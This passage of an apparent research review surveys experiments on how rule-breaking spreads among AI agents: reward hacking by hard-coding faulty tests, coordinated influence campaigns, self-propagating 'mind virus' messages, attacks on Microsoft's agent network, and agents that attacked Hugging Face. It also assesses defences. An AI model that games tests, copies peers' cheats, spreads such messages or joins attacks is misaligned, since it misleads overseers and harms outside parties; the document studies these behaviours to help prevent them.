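Peers can also influence an agent by judging its work. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) studied three agents that graded one another's answers. Each agent could use five styles of reasoning, such as working step by step. In each round, it wrote two answers in different styles, and a peer picked the better one. The agent then became slightly more likely to use the winning style and slightly less likely to use the losing one.

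Liu's "contagion coefficient" measures how far one agent's grading shifts another agent's choices. If w is the list of probabilities with which an agent picks each style, then

coefficient = (distance between w before and w after) / (length of w before).

Suppose agent A has only two styles and uses each half the time, so w is (0.5, 0.5). Agent B prefers step-by-step answers, and after a series of B's grades, A uses that style 60% of the time, so w becomes (0.6, 0.4). Dividing the distance between the two lists (about 0.14) by the length of the first (about 0.71) gives a coefficient of 0.2. Liu measured values between 0.16 and 0.35.

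These values are weaker evidence of the grader's influence than they seem, because the coefficient counts movement in any direction. A grader that picked winners at random would also produce a positive value, typically about 0.17 with five equally likely styles and 20 rounds of grading, as in Liu's measurements. The lowest values could therefore reflect no influence from the grader's preferences.

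A control experiment also gives some support to the view that the agents were already alike. Liu first gave the three graders different preferences, then gave them all the same neutral instructions. They influenced one another more under the neutral instructions (1.50 versus 1.30, on a scale where 1 means no influence). All three ran on the same DeepSeek model, so they probably shared a preference from the start and reinforced it in each other.

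Being graded by a peer is different from watching one. A grader changes which behaviour is rewarded, and the agent may never see the grader act. An agent that sees a peer cheat gets no reward for copying it and has to decide whether to do the same. Liu's experiment is therefore more relevant to teams whose members review each other's work than to the Hugging Face attack. It was also about styles of reasoning, not misconduct.

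Agents may also act together more readily once they know who their teammates are. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues simulated a social network with 40 ordinary users and ten agents running an influence campaign to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. In one setting, the researchers told the campaign agents only the goal. In another, they also gave each agent the names of its teammates. In a third, the agents also proposed tactics every five steps, and a separate agent combined the proposals into a shared plan.

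| Measure | Goal only | Teammates named | Shared planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Campaign agents' comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Original posts carrying the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Average re-shares of a campaign post by ordinary users | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

When agents were only told who their teammates were, they supported each other almost as much as they did with regular planning, though planning was better for reaching other users. Some agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason for their own. One wanted to share a post because several teammates had already engaged with it.

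But the experiment does not show that peers made the agents more willing to manipulate the public, since all ten had instructions to do that from the start. An agent also can't favour its teammates until it knows who they are, so the names were useful information. Orlando and colleagues say in their main text that they gave the agents no guidelines for coordinating, but their appendix describes the prompt that named the teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". The agents may simply have followed those instructions. All ten ran on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, and each setting had only three runs.

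### Rules that any agent can break

Willingness is easier to isolate when breaking the rule takes no special skill. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) used this approach in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, the most direct test so far. They gave 1,260 agents, in teams of three, short programming tasks with five automatic tests each. One test contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass all five. For example, one task asked for a program that identifies leap years, but a test wrongly expected 1900 to be one. An agent could leave that test failing, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer for that one case.

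The researchers told the agents that their last three attempts had failed and that only code passing every test would count. They also controlled a fourth member of each team. After the other three agents had run the tests, this member either said in the team chat that it had cheated, or said that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why. In a third of the teams, it said nothing. The researchers assigned teams to these three versions at random.

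| Model | Silent peer | Honest peer | Cheating peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All agents | 63% | 56% | 66% |

The cheating peer raised the overall rate by three percentage points, or 14 more cases of cheating among 420 agents. DeepSeek accounted for 12 of those 14. The honest peer had a larger effect, with 30 fewer cases, 20 of them from DeepSeek. The results are strong evidence that a peer can influence DeepSeek, but much weaker evidence that peers influence models in general.

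Timing explains some of the difference between models. In 86% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol had written the cheat into its code before the peer posted anything, and it never read the message. Kimi had done so in 68% of cases, but DeepSeek and Qwen in only 20%. A peer seems to matter most while an agent is still deciding what to do. But timing is not the whole explanation. The Claude models had not yet cheated when the message arrived, and more than 90% of them read it, but none cheated. Most of those that met the cheating peer mentioned its conduct in their final report.

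Most of the DeepSeek agents that met a silent peer cheated, so they evidently already knew how. The message contained no code, and each agent had a different task, so agents could learn little technique from it. The honest peer's effect is even better evidence that peers can change willingness, because no agent needs to learn how to leave a test failing.

Even so, both messages gave the agents some information about what was acceptable. The instructions banned changes to the test file but did not explicitly ban hard-coding the expected answer, so an agent unsure whether this was allowed could reasonably have taken the peer's report as a clue. The cheating peer also offered an excuse ("Everyone does it with these broken suites"), and the experiment can't separate the effect of the excuse from that of the example.

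Agents did pick up the peer's excuse. Of those that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal after meeting the cheating peer, compared with 3.4% after meeting a silent one. They often called it a rule of their own team, and one wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites". Kimi's agents called cheating normal more than twice as often after the cheating peer's message, yet they cheated slightly less. An agent can evidently borrow a peer's justification for something it would have done anyway, so this is another reason to be cautious about remarks like "peers doing it" in the Hugging Face records.

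Being in a team made little difference by itself. DeepSeek cheated in 78% of runs when it worked with a silent peer, compared with 77.5% when it worked alone in an earlier study by Ozer and a colleague.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested another rule that takes no skill to break. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered large purchases, but the certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. The scenario sometimes mentioned that another company had escaped an audit or been fined.

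News of the escape significantly reduced compliance in only two models, by 41 percentage points in Nemotron 3 Super and 28 in Grok 4.1 Fast. The fine had a much larger effect, raising compliance from 8% to 92% in Grok and from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash when the stated risk of a penalty was low.

All the models could pick a cheaper supplier, so ability can't explain these changes. But learning whether a company was fined or got away with it also gives a model information about the chance of getting caught. A model that weighs risks against benefits would respond to that information even if its peers' behavior had no other influence on it. To isolate the effect of the example, Okamoto and colleagues would need to tell the models that a company broke the rule, but not whether the authorities found out.

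### The peer's example or the system's approval

When an agent sees a peer cheat and pass, it learns both what the peer did and what the system will accept. Vaid (2026) separated the two in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* by showing agents the same cheat with different labels and sources. The study covers 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, about 80% of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The programming problems again had a faulty test, but this time the instructions explicitly banned code written for particular test inputs, so agents had less reason to think cheating was allowed.

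In most of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually with a note of whether the system had accepted it. Adding one accepted cheat to this record raised cheating from 44% to 96% in Luna, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 again never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

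These effects are very large, but several smaller comparisons, all using Luna, suggest that the teammate's example was only part of the cause.

| What Vaid changed | Cheating without the change | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| A lone agent sees a working cheat from an unnamed source | 4 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| The accepted cheat is a teammate's, not the agent's own earlier work | 72 of 84 | 84 of 84 |
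| The instructions say that code passing the visible tests is accepted (no cheat shown) | 4 of 68 | 30 of 68 |
| A note says that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| The cheating teammate recommends the cheat in the team chat | 54 of 84 | 53 of 84 |
| Six honest teammates fail the faulty test (no cheat shown) | 0% | 14% |

The sentence about acceptance had a large effect even though no peer had cheated. The comparison is imperfect because the agents that received the sentence worked alone and the others belonged to teams, but it suggests that many agents treated the automatic check as permission, despite the explicit ban. A teammate's accepted cheat gives the same impression. When a note withdrew the approval, cheating fell by 28 points, although the agents could still see what their teammate had done.

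Approval does not explain all of the cheating, however. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them later cheated. These agents could still see code that passed the faulty test, and they may have cheated because they knew a method that worked. Seeing honest teammates fail may have had a similar effect, by showing agents that an honest solution would not pass.

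Two of the comparisons test whether it matters that the example comes from a peer, and their results differ. For agents working alone, attributing the cheat to a teammate whose code the system had accepted had no more effect than showing it without a source. With only 60 agents in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten points. In the team setting, agents copied a cheat more often when Vaid presented it as a teammate's than when it appeared as their own earlier work. The code was the same in both cases, so extra technical information can't explain the gap. But an agent's own past work isn't a neutral source either, so the result doesn't show how a teammate's example compares with one from a manual.

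The teammate's recommendation in the chat made no difference, which seems to conflict with the cheating peer's effect on DeepSeek. One explanation is that Luna had already seen the code, so the recommendation added little. The models and the clarity of the rules also differed.

Experiments with scripted peers may also understate the influence of real ones. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 runs, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Vaid does not establish why, but code from another agent may look more like something the model would write itself.

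Vaid also looked inside a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, for signs that it treated an accepted cheat as permission. He trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise when the instructions allowed cheating. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. By this measure, the accepted cheat partly resembled permission, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference between the two scores may not be real.

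Seeing an accepted cheat could still influence agents on a later problem. When agents that had seen one received a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had started with an empty record. The lasting effect seems to have depended on the earlier conversation remaining in the agent's context.

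### Copying code and following plans

A peer's code can be so useful that it is hard to tell whether seeing it changed an agent's willingness to cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models on programming tasks until the models learned to fool the automatic tests. The researchers then showed three, five or ten of the resulting programs to 14 other models as references for a different task. They counted a new program as a cheat only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the usual tests and failed a stricter check.

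When shown ten programs, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 85% of the time, while GPT-5.5 cheated less than 1% of the time. Programs from source models that had missed either of two training stages led to almost no cheating, so ordinary reference code did not cause the cheating.

The kind of trick mattered a lot. Opus 4.7's rate was only 19% when the programs came from a source model that favoured a different trick. Hu and colleagues point out that the more successful trick looks like a routine configuration file, while the other has no obvious connection to the task. Some agents may therefore have included the file without recognising it as a cheat, which would make them careless but no more willing to break a rule.

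Hu and colleagues also had a cheating model write plans for the other models to carry out. The comparison below is between ten reference programs and a single plan, both from the same source model.

| Model | Cheated after seeing code | Cheated after receiving a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 16% |
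| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0% | 13% |

A model that readily copies its peers evidently doesn't always follow their plans. The two older models at the bottom of the table ignored the trick in the code but sometimes used it when a plan called for it. They may have deferred to the planner or needed the plan's clearer explanation. Anyone running a team of agents would be mistaken to treat resistance to one kind of influence as proof of resistance to the other.

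Failure also made some agents more willing to cheat. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the cheat on its first attempt, but it cheated in about a quarter of the cases where that attempt failed and it received the error report. The failed cases were presumably harder, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The pattern still resembles the Hugging Face attack, in which most agents on the board were stuck.

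### Separating the example from the information

Together, the experiments provide good evidence that peers can change how often some models break a rule they already know how to break. They provide much less evidence about how much of that change comes from the peers' example alone.

| Study | What the agent met | Does it separate example from information? |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | A malicious and a benevolent opponent | No. The agent could also be responding to betrayal |
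| Liu | Grades from a peer | No. The agent had no misconduct to imitate |
| Orlando and colleagues | The names of its teammates | No. The names were useful, and the prompt also asked for coordination |
| Ozer and colleagues | A peer's report that it had cheated or been honest | Partly. The report taught little technique but hinted at what was acceptable |
| Okamoto and colleagues | News that another company was fined or escaped an audit | Partly. Ability played no role, but the news changed the expected penalty |
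| Vaid | The same cheat with different sources and labels | Yes, in one small comparison, which found no effect from naming a teammate |
| Hu and colleagues | Programs or plans from a cheating model | No. Both contained the method |

One of these studies simulates an influence campaign, and the rest concern programming tests, games, reasoning styles or purchases. None of them has an agent decide whether to join an attack on an outside company, as the agents on the message board had to.

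An experiment that did so could build on the three-group design, in which agents see nothing, a neutral manual or a peer. Researchers would first choose a technique that the model can already carry out, and confirm this by instructing it to do so in a sealed simulation. They would then give several hundred copies an impossible task, with a simulated outside company within reach, and assign each copy at random to one of four versions of a message board:

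- The first board would not mention the technique.
- The second would describe it in a neutral manual, with proof that it works.
- The third would give the same description and proof in a post by a peer that had used it.
- The fourth would give them in a post by a peer that had tested the technique on its own machine and decided not to use it on the company.

The last two boards would contain the same technical information, so a difference in attack rate between them would show that agents respond to what a peer chooses to do. Comparing each with the manual would show whether a bad example raises the attack rate more than a good one lowers it. The posts would have to appear before the agents settled on a plan, because the peer had little influence on models that had already cheated. None of the boards should include whether anyone had objected or been caught, since the agents might respond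 to that instead.

The researchers would also need to repeat the test on several models, since a result from DeepSeek would be weak evidence of how Claude behaves. They could not include the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI has cut off access to it.

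## How far does a tactic spread, and what stops it?

On 11 July 2026, over 90% of the agents already established on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two days earlier, an agent had posted a technique for falsifying records on the same board, but it appeared in only about 7% of the transcripts. The agents' willingness to use each tactic may explain part of the difference. How far a tactic spreads also depends on how many agents see it and how many examples each agent needs before using it.

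### Two models of spread

Researchers who study how habits and rumours move through groups mostly use two models. In one of them, every contact with an adopter carries the same fixed chance, p, that an agent will adopt the tactic. After k contacts, the chance that it has done so is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each contact has a 10% chance (p) of passing on the tactic, ten contacts give a 65% chance that at least one does. An adopter that meets c fresh agents (those that haven't adopted the tactic) converts p × c of them on average, so the tactic keeps spreading only if c is more than 1/p, a rule that Papadopoulos and colleagues apply to AI agents. A modest cut in contact can therefore stop the spread. When p is 10%, an adopter that meets 12 fresh agents converts 1.2 of them on average, and the tactic spreads until few fresh agents are left. If each adopter meets only eight, it converts 0.8, and the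 tactic dies out after reaching about five agents on average.

In the threshold model, an agent adopts a tactic once a set share of its neighbours (the peers whose work it can see) has done so. Suppose ten agents, A to J, work in a row, and each sees only the work of the agents next to it. Each will copy a cheat once at least half of its neighbours use it. A starts cheating unprompted. B has two neighbours, A and C, and one of them cheats, so B cheats too. C then copies B for the same reason, and the cheat spreads down the row until all ten agents use it.

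The position of a cautious agent can matter as much as the number of cautious agents. Suppose we change one agent, E, so that it cheats only if both of its neighbours do. D still cheats, but F will not start before E, so the cheating stops at D and the other six agents stay honest. The same change to J would make no difference, because J's only neighbour is I, and J would still cheat once I did.

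The models give different predictions for what happens if all ten agents move to a shared message board. With a fixed chance per contact, the cheat spreads faster because every agent now meets A. With thresholds of one half, it doesn't spread at all, because A is only one of each other agent's nine neighbours (11%) and none of the others will start cheating on their own. To judge whether a shared board is dangerous, an operator therefore needs to know which model is closer to the truth.

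### What the measurements suggest

When agents cheat on programming tests, a single example accounts for most of the increase in cheating. Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in a team's record from zero to three. GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 17% of the time when the record showed none, 58% with one and 68% with three. If each cheat had the same independent chance of being copied, three would have raised the rate to about 89%, so the fixed-chance model predicts too much spread here. Most agents also can't have needed to see several cheats before copying, or one would have had little effect. Some agents seem to copy the first example they see, while others resist however many they see, perhaps because the cheat suited some of the problems better than others.

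Vaid then built networks of 256 agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

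That gap probably overstates the influence of neighbours, because agents were not randomly assigned cheating neighbours. Some agents also found the cheat by themselves. In a network of this size, 11% is about 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. On a second problem, no agent copied the planted cheater, and all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. It seems that whether a tactic spreads can depend on the task as much as on the network.

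Vaid also compared clustered networks with random ones. In the clustered networks, an agent's neighbours were also one another's neighbours, so an agent was more likely to see several others cheat at once. That should help a tactic spread if agents need several examples. In the random networks, Vaid shuffled the links so that cheating spread to new parts of the network sooner, which should help if one example is enough. Cheating reached 34% in the random networks and 26% in the clustered ones. This favours the view that one example is enough, but the experiment had little power to detect a difference.

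Language models also seem to need fewer examples than people do before they adopt a new behaviour. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025) ran a choice experiment on language models that researchers had already run on people. The models had lower adoption thresholds, and new behaviour spread faster and further when artificial agents took part. However, the choices concerned policies and apps, and an agent that readily copies others' choice of app might still refuse to copy them in breaking a rule.

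A small group of agents that never change their choice can also shift a whole population. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), agents met in random pairs and each picked a letter, scoring points if the letters matched. Nobody told the agents they belonged to a group, yet groups of 24 soon settled on a single letter. The researchers then added agents that stuck to a different letter.

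The minority needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In comparable experiments with people, it was about 25%. A letter that the agents tended to settle on anyway was harder to overturn and easier to introduce. By analogy, a few committed agents might spread a cheat that a model already tends to use. The analogy is loose, though, because the game rewarded agents for matching, no choice broke a rule, and the models, such as Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

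### Spreading an ideology

In the "mind virus" experiments, Papadopoulos and colleagues tested what happens when one agent tries to convert the others. They gave a team of six coding agents 30 turns each. One agent was told to spread an ideology and could only send direct messages. At the end, the researchers told the other agents that their context was about to disappear and let them write a last note to themselves. They counted an agent as converted only if its notes clearly advocated the ideology.

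Agents running on five of the six models tested adopted a concern for the welfare of AI systems. Agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash adopted the idea that AI should dominate people, but none running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 did. Few agents converted when the first one could reach only a single colleague, who would have had to persuade the rest. Much of the spread in the connected teams therefore came from one agent that kept messaging the others.

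A second set-up tested longer chains. Two agents talked for ten turns each, then lost their context and kept only their files, and any converted agent went on to meet a new one. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested a defence here, adding a short paragraph to the new agents' standing instructions that told them to refuse any request that asked them both to do something and to pass the request on. This completely stopped the spread of messages that asked agents to carry out a particular action. The researchers then tried to evolve messages that could get past the warning, but after 15 generations and more than 150 attempts on Claude Haiku 4.5, none had spread further than one agent. Some warned agents persuaded the agent carrying the message to delete it from its own files.

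This is strong evidence for a measure that takes little effort, but it has two limits. The researchers tested the warning on pairs of agents in a chain, not in the six-agent team, where a persistent agent has more time to argue. The warning also works by drawing attention to the request to pass something on, and these messages could not spread without that request. A skipped test in a code repository contains no such request, so an agent may copy it even after reading the warning.

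Outside the laboratory, mind viruses have so far spread poorly. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found about 2,000 written to get other agents to spread something. In the most prominent case, seven automated accounts wrote most of the posts, and activity soon fell off after those accounts stopped posting.

### Caution spreads too

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal network of more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The network had a public forum, direct messages, a marketplace and voting. Some attacks spread easily. In one, a single message asked an agent to send back private data and forward the instructions. The message reached all six agents in the test group and circulated for more than 12 minutes, until the agents hit limits on how many actions they could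 take. In another, a false accusation against one agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of those agents invented supporting evidence.

A few agents became more careful without anyone telling them to. One began posting warnings about suspicious content, though its instructions included only a general line about protecting its owner's data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy, which became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before. But Microsoft Research gives no refusal rates and had no similar network without the manifesto for comparison, so the agents may have learned from the earlier attacks instead.

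The Hugging Face records contain a smaller example. An agent planned to email a dataset's owner but apparently dropped the plan after a peer vetoed it. The peer was itself a leading attacker, and it objected only to the email, not to the attack as a whole. The veto worked because the agent had asked for consent and waited. Another agent allowed only 40 seconds for objections, and a cautious peer can't stop an action in that time unless it happens to be reading.

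Vaid measured the effect of a warning more precisely. In these experiments, an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team chat and reminded the others of the rule they had all been given.

| What the agents saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat, no warning | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| A cheat and one warning | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| A cheat and two warnings | 2 of 80 (3%) |
| A cheat that the system had accepted, and one warning | 82% |
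| An accepted cheat, with an honest agent's note in the record | 78 of 84 (93%) |

The warning worked very well before the system accepted the cheat, but most agents ignored it afterward. Its placement also mattered. Without a note in the record, 81 of 84 agents cheated, and adding one above the honest agent's code had almost no effect. In the networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 12% after three rounds when the 64 honest agents posted warnings and 30% when they posted none.

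### Why general distrust is no cure

Two of Anthropic's experiments suggest that if agents trusted one another less, they would copy fewer bad ideas from their peers but fail in a different way.

In the first, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the liar would eventually contradict the honest ones, but nobody told the agent that any scout might be unreliable. As the liar lied more often, accuracy fell to about 62% for Anthropic's Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The weaker models would have done better if they had been more suspicious.

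The second was the group decision in which each of four agents held facts that the others lacked. Most groups chose the worse option because they relied on facts that everyone already knew. These groups needed to trust a lone colleague more.

A rule that agents should believe a claim only if two peers confirm it would defeat the lone liar in the first experiment. But it would guarantee failure in the second, where only one agent held each of the decisive facts. Believing every lone claim would help in the second experiment but expose agents to the liar in the first. Anthropic concludes that raising or lowering overall trust can't solve both problems, and that people manage by trusting conditionally, with help from institutions such as courts and peer review.

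Asking for confirmation can also backfire. In one attack that Microsoft Research describes, one attacker controlled three agents with official-sounding names, and each told the victim to check its story with the other two. Many agents did check, received the confirmation and handed over private information. The check would have been useful only if the three sources were independent, and the victims had no way to find that out.

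Distrusting all peers would also weaken the best defence in Vaid's experiments, since an agent that ignores its peers will ignore their warnings. A better rule would treat a peer's factual claims differently from its claims about what is allowed. An agent can believe a colleague who reports that a database isn't using its index, and can test the claim. But a peer has no authority to let the agent use someone else's password. Nobody seems to have tested whether models can keep to this distinction under pressure.

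### Closing and logging channels

Operators can close channels that agents don't need for their work. For example, OpenAI intended its agents to work alone, so giving each one its own copy of the package store would have prevented the message board while disrupting the work very little.

Closing every channel would hurt the performance of agents that are supposed to cooperate, since teams with a forum often beat separate agents in tests by Wang and colleagues. Agents without a channel can also do damage, as some did when they had no way to coordinate and flooded Anthropic's job queue. The newsletter Import AI (2026) suggests giving agents a shared place to communicate, so that they are less likely to improvise one and people can watch what they write. The idea is sensible, but no experiment has yet tested whether teams with an official channel improvise less than teams without one.

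In the chain experiment, every agent could edit a file that the software loaded into its instructions at every start. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that an agent with the message in that file converted the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% when the message was in an ordinary file. Making the instructions read-only would therefore slow this kind of spread considerably. Agents could still keep notes elsewhere, but they could no longer revise their own standing instructions.

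Limits on how fast agents can act or forward messages also help. Only these limits stopped the circulating message on Microsoft's network. But they slow useful messages, including warnings, just as much, so an operator might exempt a channel reserved for alerts.

### Approval and authorship

An automatic "accepted" label did more harm in Vaid's experiments than a cheating teammate's encouragement. He recommends giving the label only after the code has passed hidden tests, which the agents can't see and so can't tailor their answers to. The extra work is mainly writing those tests and waiting for the results. Copying also fell when a note in the record said that the visible test was faulty. It dropped from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% in GPT-5.6 Terra, though only from 95% to 81% in Luna. Adding the note takes little work once someone has found the fault, and many of the agents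 on OpenAI's message board were stuck on tasks that were probably impossible.

Every message and file should also carry a reliable record of who wrote it and where its contents came from. On Microsoft's network, an attacker asked one agent to collect information from another. The first agent reworded the request, which removed all trace of the attacker. A record of each step would have let an investigator follow the request back. It would also show when five apparent sources are all repeating the same agent.

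It is less clear that authorship marks change what agents do. Agents readily copied a cheat when they knew that a teammate had written it. Telling GPT-4.1 that the record described what teammates had done and was for information only reduced copying from 86% to 80%. The marks are therefore mainly useful to the people in charge. They interfere very little with cooperation, but someone has to store the logs and protect any private data in them.

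### A way to reach a person

An agent that notices misconduct needs somewhere to report it. Import AI reports that cheating suddenly spread in a group of 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematics problems, and that other agents in the group tried to counter it but lacked the tools. In the Hugging Face case, METR found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a person, and some of those saw no easy way to do it.

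A reporting tool alone may not be enough, because other agents thought reporting was outside their task. The instructions should say that reporting is part of the job and describe what to report. Some evidence suggests that agents would use the tool. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in every run where it saw an accepted cheat, and many of Anthropic's rival agents asked for a human to intervene once they had agreed a truce. Nobody has yet compared teams that have a reporting line with otherwise identical teams that don't. People would have to spend time on false alarms, and a line that nobody answers would probably be worse than none if agents treat silence as consent.

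### Pausing the group and clearing its files

Once a tactic has spread through a team, restarting agents one by one is unlikely to remove it. If each contact with an adopter carries a 10% chance of adoption, a restarted agent has a 65% chance of picking the tactic up again within ten such contacts. Papadopoulos and colleagues similarly argue that mind viruses could spread through a network again unless the operator resets most of the infected agents at once.

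The pause also has to come quickly. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 11 July, the same delay after the first successful technique would have meant starting the pause after the hour when the most agents joined the attack. But stopping every run interrupts a lot of innocent work. Only a small minority of the agents running that week had used the board. A log of which agents had read it would have made the pause much less disruptive, because OpenAI could have paused only those agents.

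Erasing the channel agents use to share a tactic isn't enough to stop it from spreading. OpenAI deleted every message when it rebuilt the package store, but new agents had another message board running the day after the tests resumed. The rebuild hadn't changed the impossible tasks, the agents' ability to write to the store, or any habits from training.

Clearing old files is still worthwhile because later agents can use what earlier ones leave behind. The agents that broke into OpenAI's systems on 19 July used keys and code left by earlier agents. Clearing files need not hurt useful work much, since the teams studied by Tan and colleagues improved more when they kept only their best solution than when they kept their whole history. Before deleting anything, the operator should save a copy where agents can't reach it, or the messages that would show how a tactic spread will be lost.

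## Can tests of single agents show what a team will do?

Before operators deploy a team of agents, most of their evidence about how it will behave comes from tests of a model working alone, often reported as a failure rate. A low rate can be misleading about a team because it measures how often an agent comes up with a harmful tactic by itself, not how often it copies one from another agent.

### From one agent in 1,000 to hundreds

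Suppose one agent in 1,000 finds and uses a harmful tactic when it works alone. We should then expect about 1.2 out of 1,200 isolated agents to use it.

Now suppose the same 1,200 agents all read one shared channel. The chance that none of them finds the tactic is 0.999^1,200, or about 30%, so there is about a 70% chance that at least one does. If 90% of the others then copy it, the expected number of users is

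1.2 + 0.9 × (0.699 × 1,200 − 1.2) ≈ 755.

The first 1.2 are the agents that find the tactic themselves, and the rest copy it. A test of single agents would give the same result, one failure in 1,000, whether or not the operator later connected them.

The figure of 755 is an average of two very different outcomes. In about 30% of such groups no agent would use the tactic, and in the rest about 1,080 would. An operator who tested the whole group only once could easily miss the problem.

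| Agents that find the tactic alone | Others that copy it | Expected users out of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 1.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 85 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 420 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 755 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 122 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1,081 |

In a group this large, the copying rate matters most, because once one agent finds the tactic, the others can copy it and further discoveries add little. Cutting the copying rate from 90% to 9% would reduce the expected number of users from 755 to 77, while making the tactic ten times harder to find would still leave 122. But in a team of only ten, the chance that anyone finds the tactic is about 1%, so a low solo rate is much more reassuring.

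The example assumes that every agent reads the channel and that agents make discoveries independently. The 90% figure is close to the share of established agents on OpenAI's message board that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of those agents had found the board while looking for ways to cheat, so agents on an ordinary team would probably copy less.

How often a model cheats on its own doesn't predict how often it will copy a cheat either. In Vaid's programming tests, GPT-4.1 cheated less often than GPT-5.6 Terra when the team's record contained no cheat, but far more often than Terra when the record showed a cheat that had been accepted. Someone who saw only the first result would have picked GPT-4.1 as the safer model for a team.

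A group can also differ from its members without any copying. Anderson describes a spying campaign in which the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces, which other Claude agents carried out. Anthropic's monitoring failed because no single piece revealed the plan. Anderson also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can resist correction from people even if each agent accepts it.

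### Putting a peer's message in the context

Testers can also measure copying in an agent working alone by writing a post as if from a peer, placing it in the agent's context, and counting how often the agent follows it. Anderson accepts that such tests might in theory produce the same behavior as a real group would.

Single-agent tests would also need far less computing. About 400 short runs are enough to estimate a copying rate to within five percentage points. One trial of a 1,200-agent group uses three times as many agents, probably for much longer, and produces only one group outcome. For a simple tactic that an agent either copies or doesn't, an operator may learn most of what they need from a planted message and the formula above. Ozer and colleagues used a scripted teammate in much this way and found large differences between models.

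It is hard to know which peer messages to plant in a test. Many agents on OpenAI's message board kept attacking because of a mistaken belief about the scorer, which a tester writing messages in advance would probably not have thought of. Invented messages may also be less persuasive than real ones, since agents in Vaid's experiments copied the experimenters' cheats much less often than other agents' cheats.

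A scripted peer also doesn't answer questions, assign work or build on what the agent finds. Anderson argues that single-agent tests therefore can't show how a larger group would develop or what it would become able to do. A sensible compromise is to run a few real teams, save their messages and replay them to many single agents. The messages would be realistic, and most runs would still take little compute.

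### One different member

Testers also have to decide which models to put in the team. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a game about a shared danger. Six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a set risk that everyone loses everything.

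When all six players ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the group always reached the target. Almost every player put in 2 units per round, for a total of exactly 120. With one Qwen3-235B player among five Gemini players, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually put in 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last, leaving the pool at 118.

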